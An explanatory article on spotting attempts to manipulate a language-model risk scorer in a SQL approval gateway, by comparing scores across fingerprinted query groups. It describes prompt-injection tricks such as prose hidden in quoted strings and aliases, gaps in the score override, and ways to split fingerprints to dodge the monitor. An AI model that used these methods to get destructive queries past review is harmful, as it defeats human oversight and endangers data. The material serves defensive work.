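# Detecting attempts to manipulate an AI risk scorer from inconsistent scores for similar queries

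## How a language model scores query risk, and why an attacker would probe it

A language model that rates how dangerous database queries are should give similar scores to near-identical queries. When the scores for one query pattern (the form that remains after removing the parts that vary from query to query) differ widely, someone may be submitting altered copies of a harmful query to find one that the model rates as safe.

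Programs and people use statements in a language called SQL to read, add, change or delete data in a database. One careless or malicious statement can empty a table, so some organisations route every statement through a gateway, a server that holds destructive statements until a person approves them. Human approval is slow, though, and much of what reviewers approve is routine. Some gateways therefore use a fairly new kind of access control that includes a risk scorer, a language model that reads a query and rates its danger from 0 (safe) to 100. A query that scores below a chosen value, the auto-approval threshold, runs without human review.

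The detection rule comes from Querycop's *Operations Runbook*, an April 2026 guide for operators of Querycop, a gateway for PostgreSQL and MySQL databases. Other products also use language models to assess requests. hoop.dev's *AI Analyzer Reference* describes a database proxy that sends selected statements to a language model, which assigns one of three risk levels instead of a numeric score. If the call to the model fails, the statement by default proceeds based on the other checks. In Preloop's software, a model evaluates requests for approval and returns a confidence score, and requests that score below the threshold follow a fallback that the customer configures. In all of these products, a language model's verdict can be the final check before a request runs, so anyone with a harmful request has a reason to try to manipulate the model.

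### One query on its way through Querycop

Querycop's API reference uses `DELETE FROM users WHERE id=1` as a sample statement. It removes one row from the `users` table. Without the WHERE clause, it would remove every row.

A simple text parser classifies the sample statement by looking for keywords such as DELETE and DROP, and the sample is plainly a deletion. Querycop's *Known Limitations* explains that the developers let the parser err only by classing doubtful statements as more destructive than they may be. The parser ignores words inside single quotation marks because they are data, so a query that fetches a sentence containing the word DROP counts as a read.

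Querycop strips SQL comments from a query before sending it to the model. The database skips comments, so an attacker could fill them with any prose without changing what the query does. (MySQL does execute the contents of one special form of comment, and the parser leaves those comments in place.) Querycop also normalises control characters and text that matches known injection patterns. Its documentation lists no step that removes quoted strings from the model's copy of the query, although the parser blanks them for its own purposes. An attacker therefore seems able to put prose addressed to the model in quoted strings and in the names that a query's writer gives to columns and tables.

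The model receives the query and a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the gateway's developers, including warnings not to obey commands found in the SQL. It returns a score and a short reason. In the sample, the score is 85 and the reason is a missing WHERE clause, but this reason does not match the query beside it, so the entry only illustrates the format. The server acts only on the score. Reviewers see the reason in a dashboard or in Slack messages, and Querycop's runbook warns them to treat it as untrusted text. A crafted query might leave the score unchanged but still cause the model to return a reassuring reason to the reviewer who has to decide.

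A server rule then checks the raw score, the number the model returned. If the query contains DELETE or DROP and the raw score is below 10, the rule replaces the score with 50. (Querycop's list of limitations also includes TRUNCATE, which empties a table, among the keywords.) This score override is ordinary program code, so persuasive wording has no effect on it. The server then compares the resulting score with the threshold. A query that scores below the threshold runs, and the audit log records an automatic approval. Any other destructive query waits for an administrator to approve or reject it, and a rejection also disconnects the client.

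The override acts on a narrow band of scores. Here is the runbook's version of it applied to a DELETE statement, with two thresholds chosen for illustration:

| Raw score | Score after override | Outcome at threshold 30 | Outcome at threshold 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | Human review | Runs without review |
| 15 | 15 | Runs without review | Runs without review |
| 85 | 85 | Human review | Human review |

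At a threshold of 30, an attacker who lowers the score to 4 fails, but one who lowers it to 15 succeeds, because the enforcement does not cover manipulated scores between 10 and the threshold. With the threshold above 50, even the replacement score is low enough to pass. Neither document lists UPDATE among the override's keywords, although UPDATE statements can destroy data by overwriting it and the runbook asks staff to watch for UPDATE scores below 10. Querycop's assurance that a crafted query "cannot bypass server-side score enforcement" is therefore true only for the scores and statements that the enforcement covers. Querycop's developers suggest a threshold of 0 as a workaround, which sends every destructive query to a person and loses the time that automatic approval would have saved.

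### Prompt injection

The attack is prompt injection, in which someone places text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes the weakness to how developers build applications on language models. Developers combine their own instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt, then rely on the answer as though a firm boundary separated the two, but current language models enforce no such boundary. The model receives the developers' rules, the query and any sentence buried inside the query as one run of text, and has to infer which parts carry authority.

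Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack, and the two are easy to confuse here because both can occur in the same incident. In SQL injection, an attacker types SQL into a website's search box, for example, and a badly written application inserts it into its own statement, which the database then runs. Programmers can reliably prevent this by having the application send the statement and the user's values separately, so that the database never interprets the values as commands. Language models offer no equivalent separation, so Querycop's runbook calls prompt injection "inherently unsolvable at the LLM level" and lists it as an accepted risk, meaning one the developers know about and have decided to tolerate.

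AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives its customers stricter guidance. It says risk classification cannot rely on a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the request under evaluation, because that content could push the model towards a low rating. AWS recommends that fixed rules be authoritative and that the model's rating be an optional input that the rules re-check. Querycop's design partly meets this standard. Its keyword check and threshold are fixed rules, but the model's score determines the outcome for a DELETE with a raw score between 10 and the threshold.

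### Who would attempt it, and from where

Querycop's developers are mainly concerned with an attacker who reaches the gateway indirectly, through an application that uses it. Suppose an online shop has a SQL injection flaw in its search page. The shop's application logs in to the database through the gateway under its own database user name, so whatever the attacker types arrives as part of the application's traffic, and the audit log shows the shop's user name. The attacker may have no account on the gateway, no access to its dashboard and no idea which model does the scoring.

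The attacker can still see how the web page behaves. It may return a result, hang while the statement waits for approval, or lose its connection after a rejection. These signals are crude, and other faults can produce them too, but they will often be enough to tell an automatically approved query from a held one.

An employee with a database account might also probe the scorer, though the runbook does not discuss this case. A sample decision record in Querycop's API reference shows an UPDATE from the user alice with a score of 72, which the gateway sends to a human under a policy for junior developers. Someone in alice's position can write whole statements instead of fragments, and might only want a shorter wait for review.

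Neither kind of attacker needs to know in advance which wording will work. If each altered copy of a query has a probability *p* of scoring below the threshold, and the copies succeed or fail independently, then the chance that at least one of *k* copies gets through is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 5%, the chance that at least one of twenty copies gets through is about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, however. A wording that fails will often fail again after a small change, which lowers the chance of success, while an attacker who learns from each outcome may raise it. Security engineers use the term adversarial probing for submitting variants of a query and watching the outcomes to find one that gets the wanted score. Probing carries a risk for the attacker because each held copy sends the harmful query to a reviewer. How much this deters attackers depends on how closely reviewers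 read the queue.

### Attempts to sway other AI reviewers

Querycop's documentation describes no actual attack on its scorer. The evidence for similar attacks comes from related fields, and it shows more clearly that people try them than that they succeed.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes malware that its author apparently named Skynet. An anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded it to VirusTotal, a public site for scanning suspicious files, in early June 2025. The program contained a passage telling any AI model that examined the code to abandon its task and declare the file clean. The researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued the analysis. The sample looked half-finished and may have been a proof of concept, and the researchers thought its author was not good at writing prompts. They still expected such attempts to become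 more common and sophisticated.

A more elaborate example appeared a year later. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* describes a Mac backdoor containing 38 fabricated system messages meant to make an AI-assisted analysis abort or refuse. SentinelLABS attributes the backdoor with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. That June, Paganini (2026) noted in *macOS.Gaslight* that conventional static scanners did not detect the file either.

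Advertising review is closer to query scoring than malware analysis is, because advertisers need the reviewer's approval, while malware reviewers usually examine a finished file whose author isn't seeking approval. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, surveys prompt injections that the team found on live websites. Earlier real-world cases had mostly been minor, such as hidden text in résumés and in academic papers that asked AI reviewers for a favourable verdict. In December 2025 the team reported a more serious case, a scam page that sold "military" glasses and contained hidden text meant to persuade an AI advertisement checker to approve it. One page held 24 separate injection attempts, which disguised much the same message in different ways so that a filter could catch most of them and still let one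 reach the model.

Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had succeeded against an advertisement checker in real use. The page's author did not know which disguise would work and so tried many at once. An attacker probing a query gateway would instead try them one after another and could adjust after each result. The advertising case therefore supports the idea that attackers have a motive to probe, but it involves no numerical scores or series of submissions, so it does not show whether a defender would catch a prober by comparing scores.

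### The wording of the detection rule

Querycop's runbook suggests three alerts for AI scoring. If there are more than 3 score overrides in an hour, staff should investigate the SQL. If the error rate exceeds 10%, they should check on the model provider. The third alert is for the same query pattern "receiving wildly different scores", which the runbook marks as possible adversarial probing.

An engineer could program the override and error alerts as written, but the probing alert doesn't specify how far apart the scores must be, how many queries it takes, over what period to compare them, or when two queries count as having the same pattern. Querycop's list of limitations is no more specific. It advises operators to monitor score distributions for anomalies but doesn't explain how. Neither document reports a test of the rule.

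The rule is vague, but it covers a case that the override alert misses. For example, eleven versions of a DELETE statement might score between 80 and 90, and a twelfth might score 15. With a threshold of 30, the twelfth runs. No override occurs, because 15 is above 10, and the log shows only a routine automatic approval for that query. A 15 might be a fair score for a harmless deletion, so it looks strange only when compared with the other eleven scores.

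Querycop's rule works only if the gateway scores each version of a query separately. The analyser from hoop.dev instead removes the literal values from a statement, stores one verdict for the remaining shape, and reuses it for later statements of the same shape, for 15 minutes in the sample configuration. Copies that differ only in their literal values would therefore get the same score, and if an attacker manipulated the analyser into giving the first a low rating, the rest would get that rating too until the stored verdict expired. Even with separate scoring, some variation is normal because a language model can return different scores for identical text, so any numeric threshold for "wildly" different scores has to allow for that.

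## Why probing spreads the scores of one query pattern

An attacker who wants to empty the `users` table can rewrite much of a query, but has to keep the part that empties the table. For example, `DELETE FROM users WHERE 'monthly clean-up' <> ''` deletes every row because its condition, that a piece of text differs from an empty string, is always true. The attacker can replace "monthly clean-up" with a claim that the table holds only test data, or with a fake note from the gateway's developers, without changing what the statement does. All of these versions have the same query pattern once a program blanks the quoted strings.

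But the risk scorer reads the quoted strings, and the attacker relies on them to change the score. Score overrides aside, an attacker who fails at least once and then succeeds produces at least one score above the auto-approval threshold and one below it. An ordinary application that sends the same pattern all day mostly changes values such as customer numbers, which usually matter less to how dangerous the query is.

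Adding one sentence to a text can change its score substantially. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grade 100 Estonian school essays with and without an added sentence that demanded the top mark. The sentence raised every essay's score, by 2 to 16 points on a 27-point scale and by 6.43 points on average. The grading prompt had no protection against injection, whereas Querycop's prompt warns the model about it, so Querycop's scores may not change by as much. The sentence's effect also varied widely between essays, which suggests that an attacker would have to try a wording on a particular query to learn its effect.

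### Scorer noise and the effect of the text

Two things can make scores within a pattern differ: the model may score the same text differently each time, and different texts may deserve or provoke different scores. A standard result in probability, the law of total variance, separates them:

Var(S) = E[Var(S | text)] + Var(E[S | text])

S is the score of a query from the pattern, "text" is the query's exact wording, and E means an average. Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures the spread in score points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the same formula to separate the variation in a model's answers to one test question from the variation between questions.

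E[Var(S | text)] is scorer noise, the variance in scores when the same text is scored many times, averaged across texts. Var(E[S | text]) is the effect of the text, the variance that would remain if every score were replaced with the average score for its text.

Suppose every query in a pattern averages 84, and each score falls 4 points above or below that average with equal chance. The variance is 4² = 16, all from scorer noise. Now suppose an attacker sends ten altered copies, and in two of them the added text lowers the average score by 60 points, to 24. Scorer noise still contributes 16 to the variance. The average over all ten copies falls to 72, with eight copies averaging 12 points above it and two averaging 48 points below it, so the added text contributes 0.8 × 12² + 0.2 × 48² = 576. The total variance is 592, and the standard deviation grows from 4 points to about 24.

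More generally, if a share *p* of the queries contains text that lowers the average score by *d* points, the effect of the text is *p*(1 − *p*)*d*². The table applies this to the same 60-point drop:

| Queries with effective text | Scorer noise | Effect of the text | Total variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0 | 16 | 4.0 |
| 2 in 10 | 16 | 576 | 592 | 24.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 16 | 36 | 52 | 7.2 |

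If a busy application sends 99 ordinary queries with the attacker's pattern, the one manipulated query adds only about 3 points to the standard deviation, even though its score is as far from the others as before. A defender who watches only the variance could miss the manipulated query, but also checking the lowest score would reveal it.

The formula doesn't separate hostile text from harmless text. Deleting one customer's record and deleting a thousand may share a pattern but deserve different scores, and even trivial differences in wording can affect the score. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions with changes that preserved their meaning, such as typos and paraphrases. Those changes accounted for up to half of the variance in whether a given model answered correctly. However, they ran each version only once, so they could not separate the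 effect of the wording from the model's randomness, and they treat their figure as an upper limit. A gateway that scores each query once has the same problem. Its operators can separate the effect of wording from randomness by replay, which means scoring a stored query again without executing it.

The calculation also assumes that one model does all the scoring. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed a set of safety ratings and found that the choice of judging model was the largest source of uncertainty in the average rating. A change of model could therefore spread a pattern's scores even without an attacker.

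### Why an injection can work once and fail the next time

In the example above, scorer noise stayed at 16 during the attack. In practice, an attack may also raise this noise, because a model can follow an injected instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next.

Selvi (2024), in *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, gave an early account of this for the security company NCC Group. In his example, an application was supposed to judge an input that contained an instruction to answer "Secure". The application answered "Insecure", so the attack seemed to have failed, but the same input worked when Selvi repeated it. He explained that a language model assigns a score to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and that the software then often chooses among them partly at random. He advised testers to repeat an injection, or small variations on it, several times before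 concluding that an application is safe, and an attacker can use the same method to find an attempt that works.

If an injected text lowers the score by 60 points on half of its attempts, the variance from scorer noise for that text is 16 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 60² = 916, a standard deviation of about 30 points, even though the text is identical each time. This makes replay harder to interpret, because a suspicious query's scattered scores may look like ordinary scorer noise. If harmless queries with the same pattern get steady scores, the scatter is a reason to read the suspicious text.

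The success of an injected command can vary both with its wording and between repeated attempts at the same wording. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to summarise documents that contained an injected command, and took 24 samples for each of several styles of injection. A style that presented the command as a requirement of the document's owner worked in 50% of samples, while an "urgent system notice" worked in 4%. Repeated attempts were close to independent, and the researchers calculated that an attacker who sent one prompt in the better style ten times would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once.

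Repetition helped less against a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a protective warning in its prompt. From measured success rates, Aljumaily and colleagues calculated that an attacker using the best style would succeed in 77% of cases on the first attempt and 85% after ten. If the chance had been 77% for every task, ten attempts would almost always have been enough, so the attack must have failed on nearly every repeat for some tasks. *GitInject* (2026), a study of attacks on AI tools that help build and review software, found even more consistent results. Each injection worked in all five runs or in none, which the paper describes as unusual for such systems. Injected text that had such consistent effects on a risk scorer would not add to the noise in its scores.

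### How the trace depends on what the attacker sees

Research on fooling image classifiers distinguishes attacks by the feedback the attacker gets. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a score-based attack as one that uses the model's confidence scores, and a decision-based attack as one that uses only its final labels. Against a query gateway, a score-based attacker would see the risk score, while a decision-based attacker would see only whether the query ran.

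Outside attackers, such as the one in the web shop example, will usually see only whether their query ran. An employee who can read Querycop's dashboard, audit log or Slack notifications might be able to track the model's assessments. Some products hide these assessments from ordinary users. For example, AlpacaX's *Reviewing requests*, a guide to software for approving access requests, states that the requester never receives the AI's assessment.

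The invented scores below show what three kinds of attack might leave in the log of a gateway with a threshold of 30.

| Attacker's situation | Scores in order | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Sees each score | 86, 81, 84, 72, 75, 61, 52, 55, 41, 33, 24 | Downward drift |
| Sees only whether the query ran | 86, 83, 88, 85, 84, 87, 82, 86, 85, 84, 19 | Two groups |
| Reuses text that works only sometimes | 21, 84, 25, 19, 86, 23, 82, 20 | Repeated crossings of the threshold |

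The drift occurs because an attacker who sees scores can keep the changes that lower the score and drop those that raise it. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) similarly describes score-based attacks on image classifiers as reducing the model's margin against error step by step until the attack succeeds or the attacker runs out of queries. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, observed that the classifier's confidence in its original label shifted clearly over time during an attack, but showed no such trend in a series of similar but harmless pictures from a security camera.

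Scores may drift downward less often in attacks on a query scorer. An image attacker can adjust pixels by tiny amounts, but text changes in whole characters and words, and ten wordings may have no effect on a model before the eleventh works. An attacker who sees only outcomes also can't tell a score of 84 from a score of 40, since both lead to a held query. The scores of the failed attempts then show no trend, and the score of the successful one is far from the rest. A downward drift can warn the defender before any harmful query runs, but without one the spread stays normal until the query that succeeds. Unless the gateway compares that query's score with earlier ones before releasing the query, the alert comes after the harm is done.

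The Boundary Attack, a decision-based attack on image classifiers, moves along the border between two labels and crosses it repeatedly, because the attacker wants to fool the classifier with as little visible change to the picture as possible. An attacker who sends queries to a risk scorer doesn't need to keep changes small, and has no reason to continue after emptying a table. Repeated crossings are more likely when the attacker needs many approvals, for example to delete records one at a time, and the injected text works inconsistently.

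Image attacks also use many more queries. NIST says recent efficient methods typically need fewer than 1,000, and Lee and colleagues note that decision-based attacks often need up to tens of thousands. An attacker could hardly send that many destructive queries through a gateway that holds each failure for a human reviewer, so an attack will usually leave only a short trace in the gateway's log.

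Score overrides can distort the spread further. When an override raises a raw score of 4 to 50, an attacker who sees only the outcome may discard that wording as a failure, although it manipulated the model very effectively. If the other copies scored 85, the override shrinks the gap from 81 points to 35. A defender should therefore calculate spread from raw scores where the gateway keeps them. Where it keeps only the final score, Querycop marks each override in the reason text, so staff can find those queries and count them separately.

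Probing also produces many similar queries. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) studies attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, and reports that repeated paraphrasing creates large, dense groups of similar queries. A burst of near-identical deletions would deserve attention even if the risk scorer rated them all at 85.

### Attacks that leave no spread

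Score spread comes from trial and error, so an attacker whose first attempt works produces none. How often first attempts work depends on the target. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested injections against seven AI agents that browse the web, using 1,024 tasks. The original injections worked on between 0.49% and 4% of tasks. When the attacker could revise them over up to 64 attempts, success rose to 31% against the most resistant agent and 95% against the least resistant. Most of the successful attacks in that study began with failures, so comparing scores can help in such cases. In the essay experiment, by contrast, one unrevised sentence raised all 100 scores.

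The signal is therefore weakest where the scorer is easiest to fool. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, about one attacker in ten succeeds within two attempts, compared with three in four if the chance is 50%. A text that fools the model every time is worse, because the attacker can reuse it and every score will be low.

An attacker can also search for effective wordings outside the gateway. NIST describes attacks that someone builds against one model and then uses on another, and the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites work in which short phrases found with small models raised the scores that larger models gave. Someone who guesses which commercial model a gateway uses could rent access to that model and test wordings there, so the gateway would receive only the finished query. The query could still fail, because the attacker would also have to guess the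 gateway's system prompt. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks succeeded against all seven agents on 28% of tasks, but the researchers had searched separately for each agent, so the results don't settle how well wordings transfer.

Some patterns have too few queries to compare. Lee and colleagues required at least 15 similar queries before testing for a trend in the scores. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, about half of attackers would succeed by their fourteenth attempt. Comparing the highest and lowest scores takes fewer queries, but if a pattern has only two scores, 85 and 15, nobody can tell from the scores alone which is wrong. A pattern that the gateway has scored only once has no spread, however low that score is.

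## Grouping near-identical queries

A monitor needs a rule for deciding which queries share a pattern before it can compare their scores. Matching the raw text doesn't work, because the text changes with almost every query. Database engineers had the same problem when they wanted to find which kinds of query slowed a server down. They solved it by counting queries that differed only in their values as the same query, and a monitor can group scores in the same way.

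### How a program makes a fingerprint

PostgreSQL comes with an extension, pg_stat_statements, that keeps running totals for each query pattern. Booz explains in *Postgres in Production, Special Series* how the server recognises a pattern. It first parses the statement into a tree. The tree for `DELETE FROM users WHERE id = 1` has parts for the deletion, the table and the condition, which contains a column, an equals sign and a constant. The server then writes out the parts of the tree that define the query's structure, leaving out spacing, comments and the values of constants. Finally, it hashes the result into a short number that is always the same for the same input. PostgreSQL calls this fingerprint a query identifier.

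The extension displays the query with a placeholder such as `$1` in place of each constant. According to PostgreSQL's manual page *pg_stat_statements*, the rest of the displayed text comes from the first query that had the identifier, so it can include a comment that later queries lacked. A monitor that hashed the displayed text could start a new group for every new comment, which hashing the tree avoids.

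A gateway can make fingerprints without a database server by using pg_query, an open-source library that contains PostgreSQL's parser. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time in the sample deletion.

| Change | Statement | Query pattern | Same fingerprint as the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | `DELETE FROM users WHERE id = 1` | `DELETE FROM users WHERE id = $1` | – |
| Constant | `DELETE FROM users WHERE id = 2` | `DELETE FROM users WHERE id = $1` | Yes |
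| Comment | `DELETE FROM users /* test data */ WHERE id = 1` | `DELETE FROM users WHERE id = $1` | Yes |
| Condition | `DELETE FROM users WHERE email = 'test data'` | `DELETE FROM users WHERE email = $1` | No |

*Introducing pg_query for Postgres 16*, by pganalyze, the library's maintainer, shows the same rule applied to reads. In its sample output, looking up a user with `id = 1` and with `id = 2` gives the same fingerprint, while looking up a user by email gives a different one.

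Two different patterns are very unlikely to share a hash by accident. With a million patterns and 64-bit hashes, the chance that any two collide is about 1 in 37 million. But an attacker who could construct a collision deliberately might place a harmful query in a group of harmless ones, where a low score looks normal. *Introducing pg_query 2.0* explains that pganalyze replaced the cryptographic hash function SHA-1 with the faster XXH3 because grouping queries for performance statistics needs no cryptographic guarantees. A gateway could rule out deliberate collisions by hashing the same parts of the tree with a modern cryptographic function such as SHA-256.

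### Why the database's own statistics are not enough

The groups that pg_stat_statements already keeps would omit the attacker's failed attempts, which supply the high scores in the comparison. The extension runs inside the database, so a query that the gateway holds and then rejects never reaches it. PostgreSQL also updates the totals only for successful operations.

The extension also keeps no record of individual queries. As boringSQL explains in an article on the extension's limits, each execution adds to the totals for its pattern, but the values it used are not kept. By default the extension tracks 5,000 patterns and discards those with the fewest executions when it runs out of room. A pattern that an attacker has used a dozen times would be among the first discarded. The gateway therefore has to calculate fingerprints itself, before it decides whether to release a query, and store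 a separate record for each score.

### Fingerprints change between servers and versions

The same query may get different fingerprints on different servers. PostgreSQL calculates its identifier after looking up the objects a query mentions, and it represents some of them with internal numbers that vary from server to server. It used to do this for tables, which is a main reason pganalyze gives for creating its own fingerprint. PostgreSQL 18 uses the table's name instead (Paquier, 2025, *Use relation name instead of OID in query jumbling for RangeTblEntry*). PostgreSQL still uses internal numbers for functions, so if someone deletes a function and creates it again, queries that call it get a new identifier.

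PostgreSQL warns against assuming that identifiers will stay the same after a move to a new major version or a different type of processor. Identifiers may also differ between copies of a database synchronized by logical replication, which transmits changes to the data instead of the underlying files. The grouping rules also change. The release notes for version 19, dated 19 November 2026, list a change that groups FETCH commands of different sizes together (PostgreSQL, 2026).

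The library's fingerprints depend only on the text of the query, so any two servers running the same version of pg_query should agree, but different versions may not. A November 2022 release gave SELECT DISTINCT queries their own fingerprints, where previously they had shared those of plain SELECT queries, according to the library's change history (Debian's *CHANGELOG.md*, 2025). The fingerprint of `SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = 1` is `0ca858a0484f5826` in the documentation for postgast, a Python package built on the library, but `a0ead580058af585` in the pganalyze announcement, possibly because the versions differ.

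If a library upgrade changes the fingerprints, the affected patterns lose their history, and an attack that spans the upgrade splits into two groups. A monitor can avoid this by storing the library version with each fingerprint and recalculating old fingerprints from the stored queries.

Some queries have no fingerprint, because the function in postgast returns an error when it cannot parse a statement. This will happen with much of the SQL written for MySQL and with malformed statements. Querycop uses a simple text parser, so it may well send a malformed deletion to the risk scorer. An attacker could use such statements to test wordings without damaging any data, since a syntax error from the database would show that the gateway had let the query through. A monitor could group unparseable queries by blanking their quoted strings and hashing the rest, or it could hold them for review.

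### Keeping the text that the fingerprint leaves out

A fingerprint discards quoted strings and comments, where injected text can sit. This helps with grouping because all the reworded copies of the "monthly clean-up" deletion become `DELETE FROM users WHERE $1 <> $2`, so their scores can be compared directly.

If a monitor stores only patterns and scores, an analyst investigating the queries can see that one scored 15 and eleven others about 85, but not what was different about the one that scored 15. The monitor should therefore group queries by fingerprint and keep the full text of each one.

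A monitor needs both the full query as the gateway received it, which shows what the sender tried, and the full text given to the model. In Querycop's case, the second version lacks most of the query's comments and may have other changes. Replay has to use this version, since scoring a different text would not measure scorer noise. If a gateway passes comments to its model, pg_query can help an analyst find them. pganalyze notes that the library reports the position of each comment and doesn't mistake a quoted string that looks like a comment for a real one.

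Applications often send a statement with placeholders already in it and supply the values separately. The log should then include the values and whether the model received them, because a message hidden in a value cannot affect the score if the model receives only the statement.

### Groups that are too narrow

An attacker can also write prose in parts of a query that do affect the fingerprint, such as a table's alias, or temporary name. For example, `DELETE FROM users AS "expired test accounts"` deletes every row while including a message to the model. PostgreSQL treats queries with different table aliases as different, so an attacker who changes the alias on every attempt gets a new fingerprint each time. Twelve attempts then produce twelve groups with one score each, so no group has any spread.

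The pg_query library handles this case better. Its Ruby code, in Debian's *fingerprint.rb*, skips table aliases and the names that a SELECT gives to its output columns, but it doesn't skip the names that a DELETE gives to them. An attacker can end a DELETE with `RETURNING id AS "routine clean-up"`, which returns the deleted rows' IDs under a column name the attacker chose. Under these rules, that name becomes part of the fingerprint, so every rewording creates a new group.

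An attacker can also change the condition. The query can test that two strings differ, that a string has more than zero characters, or that a string is not empty. Each of these tests can be true for every row, and each has its own fingerprint. An attacker who knows about the monitor can easily evade it this way, but one who doesn't has little reason to vary the structure.

Ordinary software causes similar splits by accident. Many applications use a library that writes SQL for them, and boringSQL reports production systems in which one operation appeared under hundreds of identifiers. The article suggests merging such variants by removing aliases, putting conditions in a standard order and recomputing the fingerprint. The rules in Debian already sort some lists within a query, so selecting columns `a, b` or `b, a` gives the same fingerprint.

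Another remedy is to keep a second, coarser key for each query, such as the statement type and table. The monitor could count how many new patterns appear under each key. An application that normally deletes from `users` in two ways and suddenly uses twelve is worth investigating, even if each pattern has only one score. The count will be less informative for applications whose SQL normally varies a lot.

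### Groups that are too broad

A coarse key works badly for comparing scores. Docs.rs' *Crate sql_fingerprint* describes a tool that replaces an entire condition with an ellipsis, so a query for French cheeses becomes `SELECT ... FROM cheeses WHERE ...`. This suits the tool's purpose of giving programmers readable records of the queries their tests produce. But it would group deleting one customer with deleting all of them. Suppose half of the queries in such a group properly score about 20 and the other half about 90. The standard deviation is then about 35 points even without manipulation, and a harmful query manipulated down to 20 looks like any other small deletion.

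Even the finer fingerprints merge some queries that a security monitor would want to separate:

- **Lists of values.** The comments in PostgreSQL's *queryjumblefuncs.c*, the source file that calculates the identifier, explain that a list of two or more constants counts only once, however long it is. pg_query also treats a test against one value like a test against a list, so deleting one named customer and deleting a thousand have the same fingerprint despite the difference in risk.
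- **Tables with similar names.** Since the change that Paquier describes, PostgreSQL ignores the schema, the named section of a database that a table belongs to. A live `users` table and an archived one can therefore share a group. pg_query includes the schema if the query states it, but drops runs of two or more digits from table names, which merges `orders_2025` with `orders_2026`.
- **Blocks of code.** A DO statement runs a block of code on the server. pg_query ignores the contents of the block, so every DO statement has the same fingerprint, whether it tidies an index or empties a table. The developers chose this because such statements otherwise produced many unique fingerprints, according to Debian.

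A gateway can correct for these by adding details to the key, such as the full table name, a rough count of the listed values (one, two to a hundred, or more) and, for a DO statement, a fingerprint of the SQL inside the block. Each addition makes the groups smaller, so it should reflect a difference that affects the risk.

### Grouping free-text requests by meaning

Fingerprinting needs a grammar that separates structure from values. A written request such as "please give me access to the payroll system until Friday" has none, and a person can ask for the same thing in many ways. A monitor for such requests can group them by meaning instead. It uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two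 vectors:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. When a request arrives, the monitor compares its vector with the centre of each existing cluster, which is the average of that cluster's vectors. If the similarity to the nearest centre exceeds a chosen threshold, the request joins that cluster and the monitor updates the centre. Otherwise the request starts a new cluster.

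This method makes more false matches than fingerprinting. "Delete Ana's test account" and "delete Ana's account" are close in wording and meaning but not in risk. Raising the threshold separates more of these pairs, but also separates genuine paraphrases. The clusters can also depend on the order in which requests arrive, because each new member shifts the centre.

Another problem is that the injected text contributes to the vector. As a simplified model, suppose a request's vector is a weighted average of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for the real request and one for the injected text. If the injected text has a third of the weight, the altered request's similarity to the plain request is 0.89, so it still joins the cluster at a threshold of 0.85. If it has half the weight, the similarity falls to 0.71 and the request starts a new cluster. Two copies with unrelated injected texts of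 that weight have a similarity of only 0.5 to each other. Real embedding models don't average so neatly, but a long injected message that changes between attempts could scatter an attack across several clusters.

If a request form has fixed fields, such as system, role and duration, the monitor can avoid much of this by grouping requests on those fields and not on the written justification. Embeddings can still be useful for SQL as a second step. A monitor could replace constants with placeholders, remove comments and then cluster the embeddings of the remaining patterns. This would group structural variants without letting the text in quoted strings influence the result.

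### Time window, group size and scope

Querycop's override alert counts events per hour, but an hour can be too short a window for detecting probing because human review slows attackers down. If each held query waits ten minutes for a decision and the attacker sends one at a time, twelve attempts take about two hours, so a one-hour window never contains more than about half of them. An attacker who knows the window's length can also wait for it to pass.

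A longer window catches slower attacks but includes more harmless changes, such as a new version of the scoring model. One compromise is to keep the most recent scores for each pattern, perhaps the last 50, and discard any older than a month. This keeps enough history to compare scores for rare patterns without letting common ones fill the store. For common patterns, however, 50 scores may cover only a few minutes, so the monitor would also need an hourly or daily window. Any window should slide forward with each query, since one that restarts on the hour can split an attack across two windows.

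The minimum group size is a similar compromise. Two scores are enough to calculate a difference, but a standard deviation from a small group is unreliable. For normally distributed scores, its typical error is about 1/√(2(*n* − 1)) of its value, which is 35% for five scores and 16% for twenty. Since many attackers will succeed before a group has twenty scores, a monitor can apply a simple rule to the gap between scores in small groups and use measures such as the standard deviation only for larger ones.

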